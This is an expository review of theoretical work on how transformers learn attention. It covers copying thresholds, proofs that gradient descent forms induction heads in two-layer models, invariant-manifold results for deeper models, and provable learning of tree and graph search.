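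Symmetry reduces the attention matrix to two numbers, one for attending to every position equally and one for attending to the previous position. The most probable attention pattern minimises a function of these numbers that balances fit to the data against how unlikely the pattern was beforehand. With softmax attention, this function has two minima, near-uniform attention and copying. The copying minimum deepens as $P$ grows and becomes the lower one at $P \approx 300$ in the example studied. The most probable pattern then jumps from near-uniform attention to copying, a first-order transition. For sequences of length $\ell$, this threshold value of $P$ grows roughly as $\ell\ln^2\ell$.

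For linear attention, the theory instead predicts that uniform attention emerges continuously from zero at $P \approx 23$ (a second-order transition), and that copying gradually replaces it around $P \approx 320$. Networks trained with Adam closely matched both predictions. For linear attention, however, some runs ended in local minima, and Lavie and colleagues reported only the runs that reached the global minimum.

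Each point on these curves is a separate network, trained on its own dataset. The jump means that networks trained on 250 and 350 sequences end up with different attention patterns. It doesn't imply a sudden change during either run. Below the threshold, longer training shouldn't make copying the preferred solution. Gradient flow on the population loss can't show this transition because it assumes unlimited data. The Bayesian account can't show a plateau caused by a saddle. It also gives the same result for merged and separate key-query matrices when the embeddings are large enough, although the choice between them greatly changed the training path in Zhang's analysis.

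Lavie and colleagues give a formula that predicts the threshold for copying in softmax attention from the sequence length, the vocabulary size and the training settings. Their conclusion that the onset of copying gives no warning and is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities is therefore too strong as a general statement about forecasting. The copying minimum also exists before it becomes the lower of the two, though the loss of a network in the other minimum would not reveal it.

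Language models mostly train on fresh text, so training time and the amount of data grow together, and a sudden drop in a single loss curve could come from more training or more data. Training several networks to convergence on datasets of different sizes separates the two effects, because enough training gets a network past a saddle but does not make up for a shortage of data.

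## Two-layer proofs: how an induction head forms

The last section ended with the task of copying the previous token, which becomes useful when a second attention layer can search the copies. The two layers form an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Researchers first found induction heads by inspecting trained language models. Several papers now prove that training can produce one in a small transformer, but all of them simplify the model, and most train its layers one at a time.

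### Copying, then matching

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses the sequence *baebcabebdea* as an example. The first layer gives each token a copy of the token before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| Copy | – | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e |

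To predict token 13, the second layer compares the last token, *a*, with all the copies. It finds matches at positions 3 and 7 and retrieves the tokens there, *e* and *b*. In one version of the task, only the most recent match counts, so the answer is *b*. In another, the prediction is an average over all matches, so *e* and *b* each get a probability of one half. Averaging suits a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one, because it estimates the transition probabilities by counting past transitions.

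The first layer is needed because the *b* at position 7 initially carries no information about its neighbour. Without the copy, attention from the last token could distinguish this *b* from the others only by its position.

### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this intuition into a lower bound. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision always finds the most recent match in sequences of length $n$, then

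$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$. Two layers with one head each can do the task with a constant embedding dimension and about $\log n$ bits of precision, as long as the vocabulary has at most $n$ tokens. Doubling the sequence length therefore doubles the size that one layer needs, but costs two layers only a constant number of extra bits.

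The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has $k$ bits $f_1, \ldots, f_k$, and Bob wants to know one of them, $f_{i^*}$. Alice doesn't know which, and can send him only one message, so it must contain at least $k$ bits. Now suppose that they share a one-layer transformer and give it the sequence

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \ldots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to a question mark and every other $e_i$ to zero. The last question mark matches the one at $e_{i^*}$, so the correct prediction is $f_{i^*}$.

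In a single layer, the last token's attention to $f_i$ depends on $f_i$ and its position, but not on its neighbour $e_i$. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her tokens without knowing Bob's. For each head, she sends the weighted average of their values ($m$ numbers) and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob then adds the contributions of his own tokens to complete the calculation. The message has about $hmp$ bits, and Bob can use it to recover any bit he wants, so $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$, which is about $n/2$.

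The bound applies to transformers that are right on every sequence, so a smaller one can still be right some of the time. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer and two-layer transformers on synthetic text in which certain trigger tokens had a different successor in each sequence. The two-layer model predicted the successor with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the one-layer model.

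The bound also assumes that each token's embedding contains only that token's identity and position. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes the previous token in the embedding, and a single layer can then learn the matching step.

### What Nichani, Damian and Lee fix in advance

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent can train both layers. In their task, each position $i$ has at most one parent, an earlier position $p(i)$. These links are the same in every sequence, but each sequence has a new transition matrix $\pi$. A token with a parent follows the distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid s_{p(i)})$, where $s_{p(i)}$ is the parent token, and a token without one follows $\pi$'s stationary distribution $\mu$. If every parent is the previous position, the sequence is a Markov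 chain. The last token $s_T$ is uniformly random, and the model has to predict its successor under $\pi$. To do this, the model must store the links in its weights and estimate $\pi$ from the prompt.

The proof uses a disentangled transformer, whose layers append their output to the representation instead of adding it. Each token starts as two one-hot vectors (all zeros except for a single 1), which encode its identity and its position. Appending doubles the length of the representation at every layer but overwrites nothing, so each block of a weight matrix has a clear meaning. With enough dimensions, an ordinary attention-only transformer can do exactly the same computations.

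For a vocabulary of $S = 10$ and sequences of $T = 20$ tokens, this model has 5,700 weights. When Nichani and colleagues trained all of them, only three blocks became large. The first let positions attend to their parents, the second compared the last token with the copied tokens, and the third output the identities of the tokens that matched. For the theorem, they fixed the third block at the identity matrix and set all weights outside the three blocks to zero. This leaves a position matrix $A^{(1)}$ and a token matrix $A^{(2)}$, which together have 310 usable weights. The restriction to these blocks is based on experiments, and nobody derived it from the full model's training equations.

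Training starts with $A^{(1)} = 0$ and $A^{(2)} = \beta_0 I$, where $\beta_0$ is small and positive. Gradient descent then proceeds in two stages, updating only $A^{(1)}$ in the first and only $A^{(2)}$ in the second.

### The gradient that finds the parent

At the start, the second layer attends almost uniformly, so the model predicts each token with roughly its overall frequency $\mu$. Suppose that position $i$ now attends slightly more to position $j$. This matters only if $s_j$ equals the last token $s_T$, in which case position $i$ gets a little more attention in the second layer and the predicted probability of $s_i$ rises. The loss falls if $s_i$ is a likely successor of $s_T$. Averaging this benefit over all sequences gives the signal

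$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\, P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\right] - 1$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ in the first layer. In continuous time, and up to an error that shrinks with the sequence length, training follows

$$\frac{dA^{(1)}_{ij}}{dt} = \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\, a_{ij}\left(g_{ij} - \sum_k a_{ik}\,g_{ik}\right)$$

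A position's score rises if its signal is above the current average.

When $j$ is the parent of $i$, the signal has a familiar meaning. The $\chi^2$ mutual information between two random variables $Y$ and $Z$ is

$$I_{\chi^2}(Y; Z) = \sum_{y,z} \frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)P(z)} - 1$$

The $\chi^2$ mutual information between two variables is zero if they are independent and grows with the strength of their dependence. When $s_j$ is the parent of $s_i$, $P(s_j = s, s_i = s') = \mu(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)$. Substituting this into $g_{ij}$ gives exactly the $\chi^2$ mutual information between $s_i$ and its parent, averaged over transition matrices.

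For any other earlier position, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives an upper bound:

$$g_{ij} \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_{p(i)}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_j)$$

The data processing inequality implies that the parent has the largest signal. Passing information through an intermediate variable cannot increase it, and every other earlier token is related to $s_i$ only through the parent. Under the theorem's assumptions, each of those tokens therefore carries strictly less information about $s_i$ than the parent does. The parent's score grows fastest from the first step, and its lead keeps growing because the equation multiplies each signal by the current attention. A position with no parent gets no signal from any earlier token and continues to attend roughly uniformly.

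In the second stage, symmetry keeps $A^{(2)}$ equal to a multiple $\beta$ of the identity, apart from a constant that doesn't affect attention. Nichani and colleagues proved that, for a Markov chain, $\beta$ grows to order $\log T$, at which point the second layer attends almost only to matching copies. The final loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times $\log T / T^{c\gamma}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on how small the transition probabilities can be. For branching graphs, a smaller effective length replaces $T$ because tokens on different branches are not independent samples.

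The trained model also works for new transition matrices very different from those in training, provided that no transition is too rare. This is much stronger generalisation than one layer of linear attention achieved on regression. That layer stored the covariance of its training inputs, whereas this model stores only the links between positions and takes the transition probabilities from the prompt.

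### A chain that repeats or alternates

Consider a chain with two states, $+1$ and $-1$, where the correlation $\rho$ between neighbouring tokens is $+0.8$ or $-0.8$ with equal chance. In the first case each token repeats the previous one 90% of the time, and in the second it switches 90% of the time. For a position $k$ steps back, the sum in $g_{ij}$ simplifies to

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho^{k+1}\right]$$

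while the $\chi^2$ mutual information is $\rho^{2k}$.

| Steps back | Gradient signal | $\chi^2$ mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (the parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.17 |

The two columns agree only at the parent. The token two steps back is informative, but its signal is $+0.512$ for one kind of chain and $-0.512$ for the other, and these cancel. Three steps back, the power is even, so both kinds of chain contribute $+0.41$. The gradient therefore computes the mutual information only for the parent and stays below the parent's value elsewhere, which is enough for the proof.

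At position 6 of a long sequence, attention starts at one sixth for each position, and the average signal is 0.22. The scores for the parent and for the position three steps back both begin to rise, at rates proportional to 0.42 and 0.19. As attention moves to the parent, the average signal increases, and once it passes 0.41, the score for the position three steps back starts to fall.

Once the first layer has finished training, the second layer predicts a repeat with probability $0.5 + 0.4\tanh(\beta/2)$ in a long chain with correlation $+0.8$. This probability is 0.80 for $\beta = 2$, 0.89 for $\beta = 4$ and almost exactly the correct 0.9 for $\beta = 6$.

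The example also shows why the theorem requires the average transition matrix to be uniform. If the correlation were always $+0.8$, a token's signal for attending to itself would be 0.8, larger than the 0.64 for attending to its parent. The first layer would learn to copy each token onto itself, and the second would predict that the last token repeats, which is a reasonable rule for such data but not an induction head.

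The result also depends on the starting value of $A^{(2)}$. The first layer's gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$, so the first layer never changes if $\beta_0 = 0$, and the parent's score falls fastest if $\beta_0$ is negative. The second layer must therefore start with a weak preference for matching tokens for the first layer to learn what to copy. The theorem explains how training finds the links between positions, but it assumes much of the matching step.

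### Training all the layers together

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, removed both the stages and the built-in matching. Their prompt contains $N$ item-label pairs, followed by a copy of one item whose label the model must predict. Items and labels are vectors of dimension $D$. Each item also has a random position vector $p_i$, and its label has the position vector $Mp_i$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of a vector. The first layer can use $M$ to connect a label with its item.

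The model is again a disentangled transformer with two softmax layers, this time with a trained output matrix and a squared-error loss. Its $28D^2$ weights (114,688 for $D = 64$) all start at zero. Muşat and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the population loss moves the weights in only 19 dimensions, regardless of $D$ and $N$.

The proof uses symmetry, much as the regression proof did to keep $z$ and $Z$ at zero. Suppose that rotating or reflecting all items and labels by the same orthogonal matrix $E$ leaves the data distribution unchanged, as it does for Gaussian vectors. The average gradient then can't prefer any direction. For a block $G$ of the gradient that connects item or label vectors with each other, this means

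$$G = E\,G\,E^\top \quad \text{for every orthogonal } E$$

Taking $E$ to flip the sign of one coordinate shows that every off-diagonal entry of $G$ equals its own negative, so it is zero. Taking $E$ to swap two coordinates shows that all the diagonal entries are equal. $G$ is therefore a multiple of the identity. Blocks that connect item or label vectors with position vectors are zero because the two kinds of vector can change sign independently. Blocks that connect positions with positions have the form $aI + bM$, where $a$ and $b$ are free.

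The first layer has 3 free parameters, the second has 12 and the output matrix has 4, for a total of 19. Zero weights have this structure and every gradient step preserves it, so training that starts from zero stays within these 19 dimensions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models with many layers.

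In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they make up the induction head:

- $\alpha$, in the first layer, makes each label attend to its own item.
- $\beta$, in the second layer, makes the query attend to the label that has copied a matching item.
- $\gamma$, in the output matrix, outputs the label that the second layer retrieves.

When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the head formed in much the same way, but slightly earlier. This experiment suggests that the other 16 play no essential role, but the theorem does not rule out that they affect the path.

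### Why the time grows as $N^2$

The timing theorem covers only the restricted model, in which $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the only trainable numbers. It also assumes that training follows gradient flow from zero, that the vectors for items, labels and positions are orthonormal, and that the query always refers to the last pair. Even with the query fixed in this way, the model can't succeed by memorising a location, because the position vectors are random. Under these conditions, $\gamma$ passes one half first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$, at times that grow as $N$, $N^2$ and $N^2$ respectively.

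With zero weights, both layers attend uniformly, so the second layer returns the average of everything in the prompt. This average contains a little of the right label, which is one of $2N+1$ tokens, so increasing $\gamma$ immediately reduces the loss, at a rate of about $1/N$. But using this average reduces the loss only from 1 to $1 - \frac{1}{2N+3}$.

Next, $\beta$ can start to grow because uniform attention in the first layer gives the label a weak copy of its item. The copy has a strength of about $1/(2N)$, and the label makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of the output, so the gradient is of order $1/N^2$. For long prompts, until the loss starts to drop, the restricted equations become approximately

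$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{e^\alpha}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \frac{\beta e^\alpha}{2N^2}$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ speed up each other's growth, because a larger $\alpha$ strengthens the copy and a larger $\beta$ makes the copy more useful. Dividing one equation by the other gives $\alpha = \beta^2/2$. $\beta$ passes one half at $t \approx 0.96N^2$ and $\alpha$ at $t \approx 1.7N^2$, and both rise sharply near $t = \sqrt{2\pi}\,N^2 \approx 2.5N^2$, when the loss drops. With 100 pairs, the loss stays close to 0.995 until roughly $t = 25{,}000$, and doubling the number of pairs quadruples the time before the drop. These constants come from the approximation, while the theorem gives only the powers of $N$.

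This plateau occurs because a long prompt dilutes the useful signal in both layers, so the weights move only slowly from their starting value of exactly zero. Unlike the plateaus in linear attention, it doesn't depend on the size of the initial weights.

The head is only beginning to form when $\alpha$ reaches the threshold of $1/2$. At that point, a label gives its own item only 1.65 times as much attention as any other token it can see. With 100 pairs, the last label gives 0.8% of its attention to its own item.

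| Claim by Muşat and colleagues (2025) | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training stays in 19 dimensions | Proved | Zero start, population loss, rotation-invariant data |
| Weights trained on random samples have the same structure | Observed | Stochastic gradient descent |
| Three numbers form the head, and the other 16 are unnecessary | Observed | Training with and without the other 16 |
| Order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, with times growing as $N$, $N^2$, $N^2$ | Proved | Only these three train, orthonormal inputs, query from the last pair |

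### Which layer learns first

Nichani and colleagues train the first layer before the second, but in Muşat and colleagues' model the second layer starts to learn first. The order differs because of the starting weights. While the output and matching weights are zero, the first layer has no gradient and can't learn. Nichani and colleagues start with both nonzero, so their first layer can learn immediately.

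Bietti and colleagues had already found the same top-down order. They froze the embeddings and value matrices at their random initialization and trained the second layer's output matrix and both layers' key-query matrices. When they kept some of these trainable matrices frozen for the first 300 steps, the key-query matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its part. The output matrix could learn under uniform attention because the right successor always appears somewhere in the prompt, while other tokens appear only by chance.

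Their theorem shows that three gradient steps are enough to form an induction head: one on the output matrix, one on the second layer's key-query matrix and one on the first layer's. It assumes unlimited data, high-dimensional embeddings and a single trigger token per sequence. The calculation also uses a linear approximation of the second layer's softmax for the last step, and lets only part of each token's representation reach the keys, queries and values. Nichani and colleagues call the argument heuristic and note that it requires a vocabulary much larger than the prompt length, whereas their own theorem requires the opposite.

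Stage-wise training is still the usual way to make such proofs manageable. In March 2026, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* listed only two earlier training analyses of softmax transformers with several layers, both stage-wise. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) assumes a first layer that copies the previous token and analyses only the second layer. Freezing one part can hide how the parts affect each other. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's symbol-detection task, the attention and output weights reached their final state at the same time under ordinary training. They acknowledge that their three-phase analysis can't explain this.

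### Tokens with several parents

When each token has one parent, one head in the first layer is enough. If the next token depends on the last two or three tokens, several heads may each have to copy a different one, and a proof must explain how they come to specialize this way. Nichani and colleagues saw this specialization in experiments but did not prove it.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves that training can form a version of an induction head. Between the model's two attention layers is a feed-forward layer with a trainable weight for every small set of heads. These weights determine which of the tokens copied by the first attention layer must match. Gradient flow trains the feed-forward layer first, then the first attention layer, and finally a single number that sharpens the second layer's attention. The trained model finds earlier places in the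 prompt where the selected tokens match the current ones, and averages the tokens that came next.

The selected set $\mathcal{S}$ maximises a modified $\chi^2$ mutual information. If all token combinations are equally common and the vocabulary has $d$ tokens, this quantity is

$$\log \tilde{I}(\mathcal{S}) = \log I_{\chi^2}(\mathcal{S}) - |\mathcal{S}| \log d$$

so it is worth including another token only if it multiplies the information by more than $d$. The penalty reflects the fact that longer matches are rarer. But it doesn't shrink as the prompt gets longer, so the model can permanently ignore a real parent even when the prompt contains enough data to use it. Converging to an induction head is therefore not the same as converging to the best predictor.

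The proof also relies on a strong assumption about the starting weights, that each head already favours a different distance back. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but with three heads and a window of three tokens, their formula requires each head to start with at least 98.9% of its attention on its own distance. The first attention layer can already copy almost perfectly before training, so the theorem explains little about how heads come to specialise. The three stages have very different speeds (exponential, polynomial and logarithmic), which is a reason to expect the same order in joint training, and simulations showed that order.

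*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) identifies a further difficulty, called head collapse. If every head attends to the most informative token, several may attend to the same parent instead of covering the others. The paper changes the training objective to prevent this.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers need only one head each to represent the counting predictor for Markov chains of any order $k$. The head in the first layer averages the last $k$ tokens with weights proportional to powers of 3, so that different histories give different averages, and the feed-forward layer decodes the result. This is an existence result. The paper's training theorem covers only $k = 1$, with training again split into two stages, the feed-forward layer assumed to work perfectly, and most other weights fixed.

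### When a positional shortcut is easier

The training data can also favour a solution that isn't an induction head. Kawata and colleagues studied sequences made of $\ell$ random tokens, a trigger and its successor, another $\ell$ random tokens, and the trigger again. The model has to predict the successor. It can do this by locating the earlier trigger or by using the sequence's length, since the successor is always in the middle. Both methods are perfect on the training data, but only the first works if the two runs of random tokens have different lengths.

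They analysed one large gradient step on the value matrix, followed by one on the key-query matrix. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of gap length $\ell$, the outcome depends on the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

With $K$ possible trigger tokens, the layer learns to match when $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/K$, and fails on some unequal gaps when $R$ is above another threshold of the same order. A wide range of gap lengths weakens the shortcut, because it has to learn a separate position for each length, while matching works for all of them. More triggers weaken matching, because the layer must learn each one separately.

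A single gap length gives $R = 1$. Ten equally likely lengths give $R = 0.34$ if they run from 1 to 10 and $R = 0.14$ if they run from 10 to 19, so the second range favours the induction head more.

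## Extending proofs to deeper transformers and longer reasoning

The two-layer proofs were manageable because they fixed most of the model in advance or because symmetry confined training to a few dimensions. Both approaches get harder with more layers. Proofs for deeper models and longer chains of reasoning still set some weights by hand, or show that the loss reaches its minimum without identifying what the model computes at that minimum.

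### What depth adds

Each layer's gradient depends on what all the other layers are currently doing. The simplest model of this is a product of $L$ weights trained towards 1. If all of them start at $w_0$, they stay equal and follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{L-1}(1 - w^L)$$

A product of $L > 2$ weights, each starting at a small value $w_0$, takes about $w_0^{-(L-2)}/(L-2)$ units of time to escape from zero. With $w_0 = 0.01$, this is 100 units for three weights, 5,000 for four and about 330,000 for five. Attention layers don't simply multiply, but they slow each other's learning in a similar way, as the two layers of an induction head do.

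Layers also share a representation, so one head's output can interfere with what another head reads. Proofs usually avoid this with a disentangled transformer, in which each head writes into its own subspace. Because heads also pass on what earlier heads wrote, $L$ layers of $H$ heads need $(1+H)^L$ subspaces. Five layers with one head each need 32, but 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of the smallest GPT-2, need more than $10^{13}$, so real models can't keep everything separate.

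Feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, which breaks many of the symmetries behind these proofs. A deep model can also often solve the same task using different layers. An induction head needs heads in two different layers, so with one head per layer, a three-layer model could form an induction head in 3 ways and a twelve-layer model in 66.

### Two heads that start equal

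Heads in the same layer pose a separate problem. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that their order doesn't matter because the layer adds their outputs, and that splitting one head into two copies, each with a share of its output, leaves the layer's output unchanged. Because order doesn't matter, two heads that start with equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal throughout training.

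Take Zhang's linear attention layer with separate keys and queries, long prompts and input variances of 1 and 0.5. It needs two heads, one for each direction. If both start with the same $u$, $k$ and $q$, the layer predicts

$$\hat{y} = 2u\,(g^\top k)(q^\top x_{\text{query}})$$

which a single head could also produce. The heads learn the high-variance direction together, the loss falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and it never falls any further.

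At that point each head supplies half of the coefficient, so $ukq = \frac{1}{2}$ and, if the three have equal size, $u = 0.79$. Now add small components along the other direction, $a$ to the first head's key and $b$ to its query, with $-a$ and $-b$ for the second head. The terms with one small factor cancel between the heads, but the products $ab$ and $(-a)(-b)$ add up. Gradient flow then gives, to first order,

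$$\frac{da}{dt} = 0.2\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 0.2\,a$$

If $a = b = 0.001$, the heads take about 35 units of time to separate, and each tenfold reduction in the initial difference adds about 12 units. Equal heads are therefore a saddle, which training leaves easily, but only if something makes the heads differ.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* proves that unspecialised softmax heads also form an invariant set in its model, so only unequal starting weights or the randomness of stochastic gradient descent can separate them. Weights inspected during this separation can contain components that the finished circuit lacks. In simulations for *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, three heads had to learn three positions of decreasing importance. While they were separating, the first head temporarily acquired a negative version of the third position's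 feature, which cancelled an error caused by the third head's leftover attention to the first position.

### An invariant manifold for inductive tasks

The 2026 paper by Musat and colleagues extends the earlier 19-dimensional result to a class of tasks and to any number of attention layers. In these block-list tasks, the prompt is a list of short blocks of tokens, and the model must complete the last block. In associative recall, the correct completion of *ab gh cd a* is *b*. In two-hop induction, the correct completion of *bc ab a* is *c*, because *b* follows *a* and *c* follows *b*. The class also includes in-context n-grams, where the model must match several tokens before copying the next one.

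The theorem requires three symmetries in the data:

- Common tokens come in associated pairs, and exchanging one pair for another leaves the data distribution unchanged.
- Each block has a random positional offset, so positions are informative only within a block.
- Rare tokens get new random vectors in every prompt, so the model can't memorise them.

The theorem also assumes orthonormal embeddings, merged key-query matrices, and fixed value maps that make each head write into its own subspace.

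These symmetries leave an attention head with few options. Consider a block $G$ of the average gradient that connects token vectors with token vectors. Exchanging pairs must leave it unchanged, so all its diagonal entries are equal, all entries that link a token with its partner are equal, and all other entries are equal. Centring the embeddings removes the last group, which leaves

$$G = c_1 I + c_2 C$$

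where $C$ maps each token to its partner. A head can therefore learn to look for the same token or for its partner. A similar argument for positions leaves only "the same position" and "$j$ positions back" within a block.

With two tokens per block, this makes four elementary actions. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the first layer has 4 trainable directions. The second layer's queries and keys can each come from either the original tokens or the first head's output, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 4 = 16$ more. The output matrix adds 8, for a total of 28. The same count for five layers is 1,428.

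Musat and colleagues call the set of weights built from these directions the Invariant Manifold of Inductive Reasoning. When the weights are on the manifold, applying one of the symmetries to a prompt leaves every attention score unchanged and only relabels the output. The average gradient therefore has the same symmetry, so training that starts on the manifold stays there, as in the 19-dimensional result.

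The theorem proves that the manifold is invariant, but not that it attracts training that starts elsewhere, as training from random weights ordinarily does. The set of weights where two heads are equal is also invariant, yet even the slightest difference between the heads grows during training. Musat and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They observed the weights aligning with the manifold during training, but only in small models on synthetic tasks.

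They also extend the result to feed-forward layers, relying on a sketch of how to handle learnable value maps. One step looks wrong because it requires the activation function to commute with rotations of the position vectors, and functions applied to each coordinate generally don't. For example, a half-turn changes 1 to −1, and applying ReLU afterwards gives 0, but applying ReLU before the half-turn gives −1.

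### Memorising against looking up

In the two-layer experiment, only four of the 28 coordinates grew much. Three of them, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, form the induction head from the previous section. The fourth, $\delta$, lets the output matrix map a token to its usual partner, so the model can answer from memory without attention. With only the first three, the model's accuracy on in-context lookups was 75%, compared with 77% for the full model. With only $\delta$, it correctly answered 99% of the questions that required memory and 1% of those that required a lookup.

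Memorisation needs a single coordinate and usually appears first. Once it has, prompts that it already solves no longer train the induction head. Let $f_r$ be the proportion of rare tokens, and let $f_v$ be the proportion of common tokens whose next token differs from their usual partner. Musat and colleagues proved that memorisation multiplies the induction head's gradient by about

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)f_v$$

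If both proportions are 0.1, the head keeps only 19% of its gradient. Repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in a long prompt multiplies the gradient by about $b$, which helps explain why repetitive data encourages in-context learning. Both theorems compare gradients at fixed weights, so they make a delay plausible but don't predict its length. The first also assumes that memorisation is complete, that the vocabulary is large and that the memorised partner doesn't occur elsewhere in the prompt.

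### Which induction head wins

Induction heads can also compete with each other. Musat and colleagues trained a three-layer model in which the induction head could use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They varied two starting weights, the strength of matching in layer 2 and the strength with which layer 3 matches copies made by layer 2, and recorded which pair of layers won out in several thousand training runs.

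The circuit in layers 2 and 3 won when its own weights started large. But a strong initial match in layer 2 tended to favour the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which doesn't use that weight. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 won only when both starting weights were large. Musat and colleagues suggest an indirect effect, in which the circuit in layers 2 and 3 holds back the one in layers 1 and 3, so that the circuit in layers 1 and 2 can win. The boundaries between the winning circuits fit this account, since they were sharp around the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and blurred between the other two, which share their first layer.

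This map covers a restricted case, because all other weights started at zero and the researchers projected the model back onto just seven dimensions of the manifold after every step. It shows that the outcome can depend on the initialization in complicated ways, but it can't be used to predict the outcome from ordinary random weights.

### Finding a circuit in a five-layer model

The manifold also provides a list of possible components to search for in a trained model. Musat and colleagues trained five-layer models with one head per layer on two-hop induction. They projected the weights onto the 1,428 directions, then repeatedly removed the direction whose loss mattered least, until any further removal would push the loss over a limit. The search found a different circuit in each of two models:

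| Weights kept | Accuracy, first model | Accuracy, second model |
|---|---|---|
| All trained weights | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Directions left by the search | 0.922 (7 directions) | 0.844 (5 directions) |
| Four essential directions | 0.594 | 0.719 |

In the second circuit, given the prompt *bc ab a*, layer 1 copies each token's predecessor. In layer 2, the *b* in *ab* attends to the *c* that followed the earlier *b* and stores it. In layer 3, the final *a* attends to that *b* and retrieves the stored *c*. The model thus looks up the second hop before the first. The first circuit uses layers 1, 3 and 4, and its last lookup compares stored positions instead of tokens.

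Both models could therefore do the task equally well with different internal steps. A person would probably have written down the four essential directions as the circuit, but in the first model those four account for much less than the full accuracy. The other three directions look minor but also matter. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/64, so the test batch probably held 64 prompts, and the apparent gain from projecting the first model is a single prompt.

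Musat and colleagues trained these models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately and generally doesn't preserve the manifold. The projection didn't reduce accuracy, which is some evidence that training approaches the manifold anyway.

### Reasoning in written steps

A model can also get more computation by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and reading them back. Each step passes through the same layer again, so one layer can perform computation that would otherwise take several. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a chain of thought to train a one-layer softmax transformer to find paths in trees.

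The prompt lists a tree's edges as (parent, child) pairs and gives a root and a goal. Going from the goal to the root is simple because every node has only one parent. One head learns to find the edge whose child is the current node. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and brings the loss below $\epsilon$ in roughly $1/\epsilon$ steps, the usual slow rate for attention that must become perfectly sharp.

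Going from the root to the goal is harder, because a node can have several children. The model first writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. Suppose the path from root 1 to goal 7 has edges (1, 3) and (3, 7). The first head finds (3, 7) and writes it in reverse as (7, 3), then finds (1, 3) and writes (3, 1). At node 1, the second head detects the root and changes a flag that makes the first head search its own earlier outputs instead of the original edges. The first head then reverses (3, 1) to (1, 3) and then (7, 3) to (3, 7).

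Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns this procedure too, and that it works on trees of other shapes and sizes made from the same set of nodes. All trained weights start at zero, but the two heads have different jobs before training begins because the fixed value matrices let the first write only nodes and the second only the flag. The symmetry problem therefore never arises, and the paper overstates its result when it describes the heads as specialising autonomously. The model is also trained on every correct intermediate step, so the theorem explains how it learns to carry out each step and when to change direction, but not how it might discover the strategy of going backwards first.

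### Learning to search a graph

Finding the path from the goal to the root of a tree requires no real search, because that path never branches. Ma and Sojoudi's *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026) studies directed graphs, which can have dead ends and cycles. Depth-first search moves from the current node to an unvisited child if there is one, and otherwise back to the node it came from.

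In the two-layer model, the first layer copies the previous token. In the second layer, a forward head adds a score for each child of the current node and subtracts a score for each visited node, while a backtracking head gives a score to the node the search came from. The forward score must be larger so that the model backtracks only when the current node has no unvisited children.

Ma and Sojoudi trained the second layer's key-query blocks on a single graph with its nodes relabelled in every possible way. This symmetry reduces four $N \times N$ matrices to eight numbers. Under gradient flow, the forward weights grow like $2\log t$ and the backtracking weights like $\log t$, so the forward head dominates. For every directed graph with $N$ nodes, the loss on valid next moves is at most a constant times $t^{-(N-1)/N}$. The proofs are available in Lean, a language in which a computer checks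 every step.

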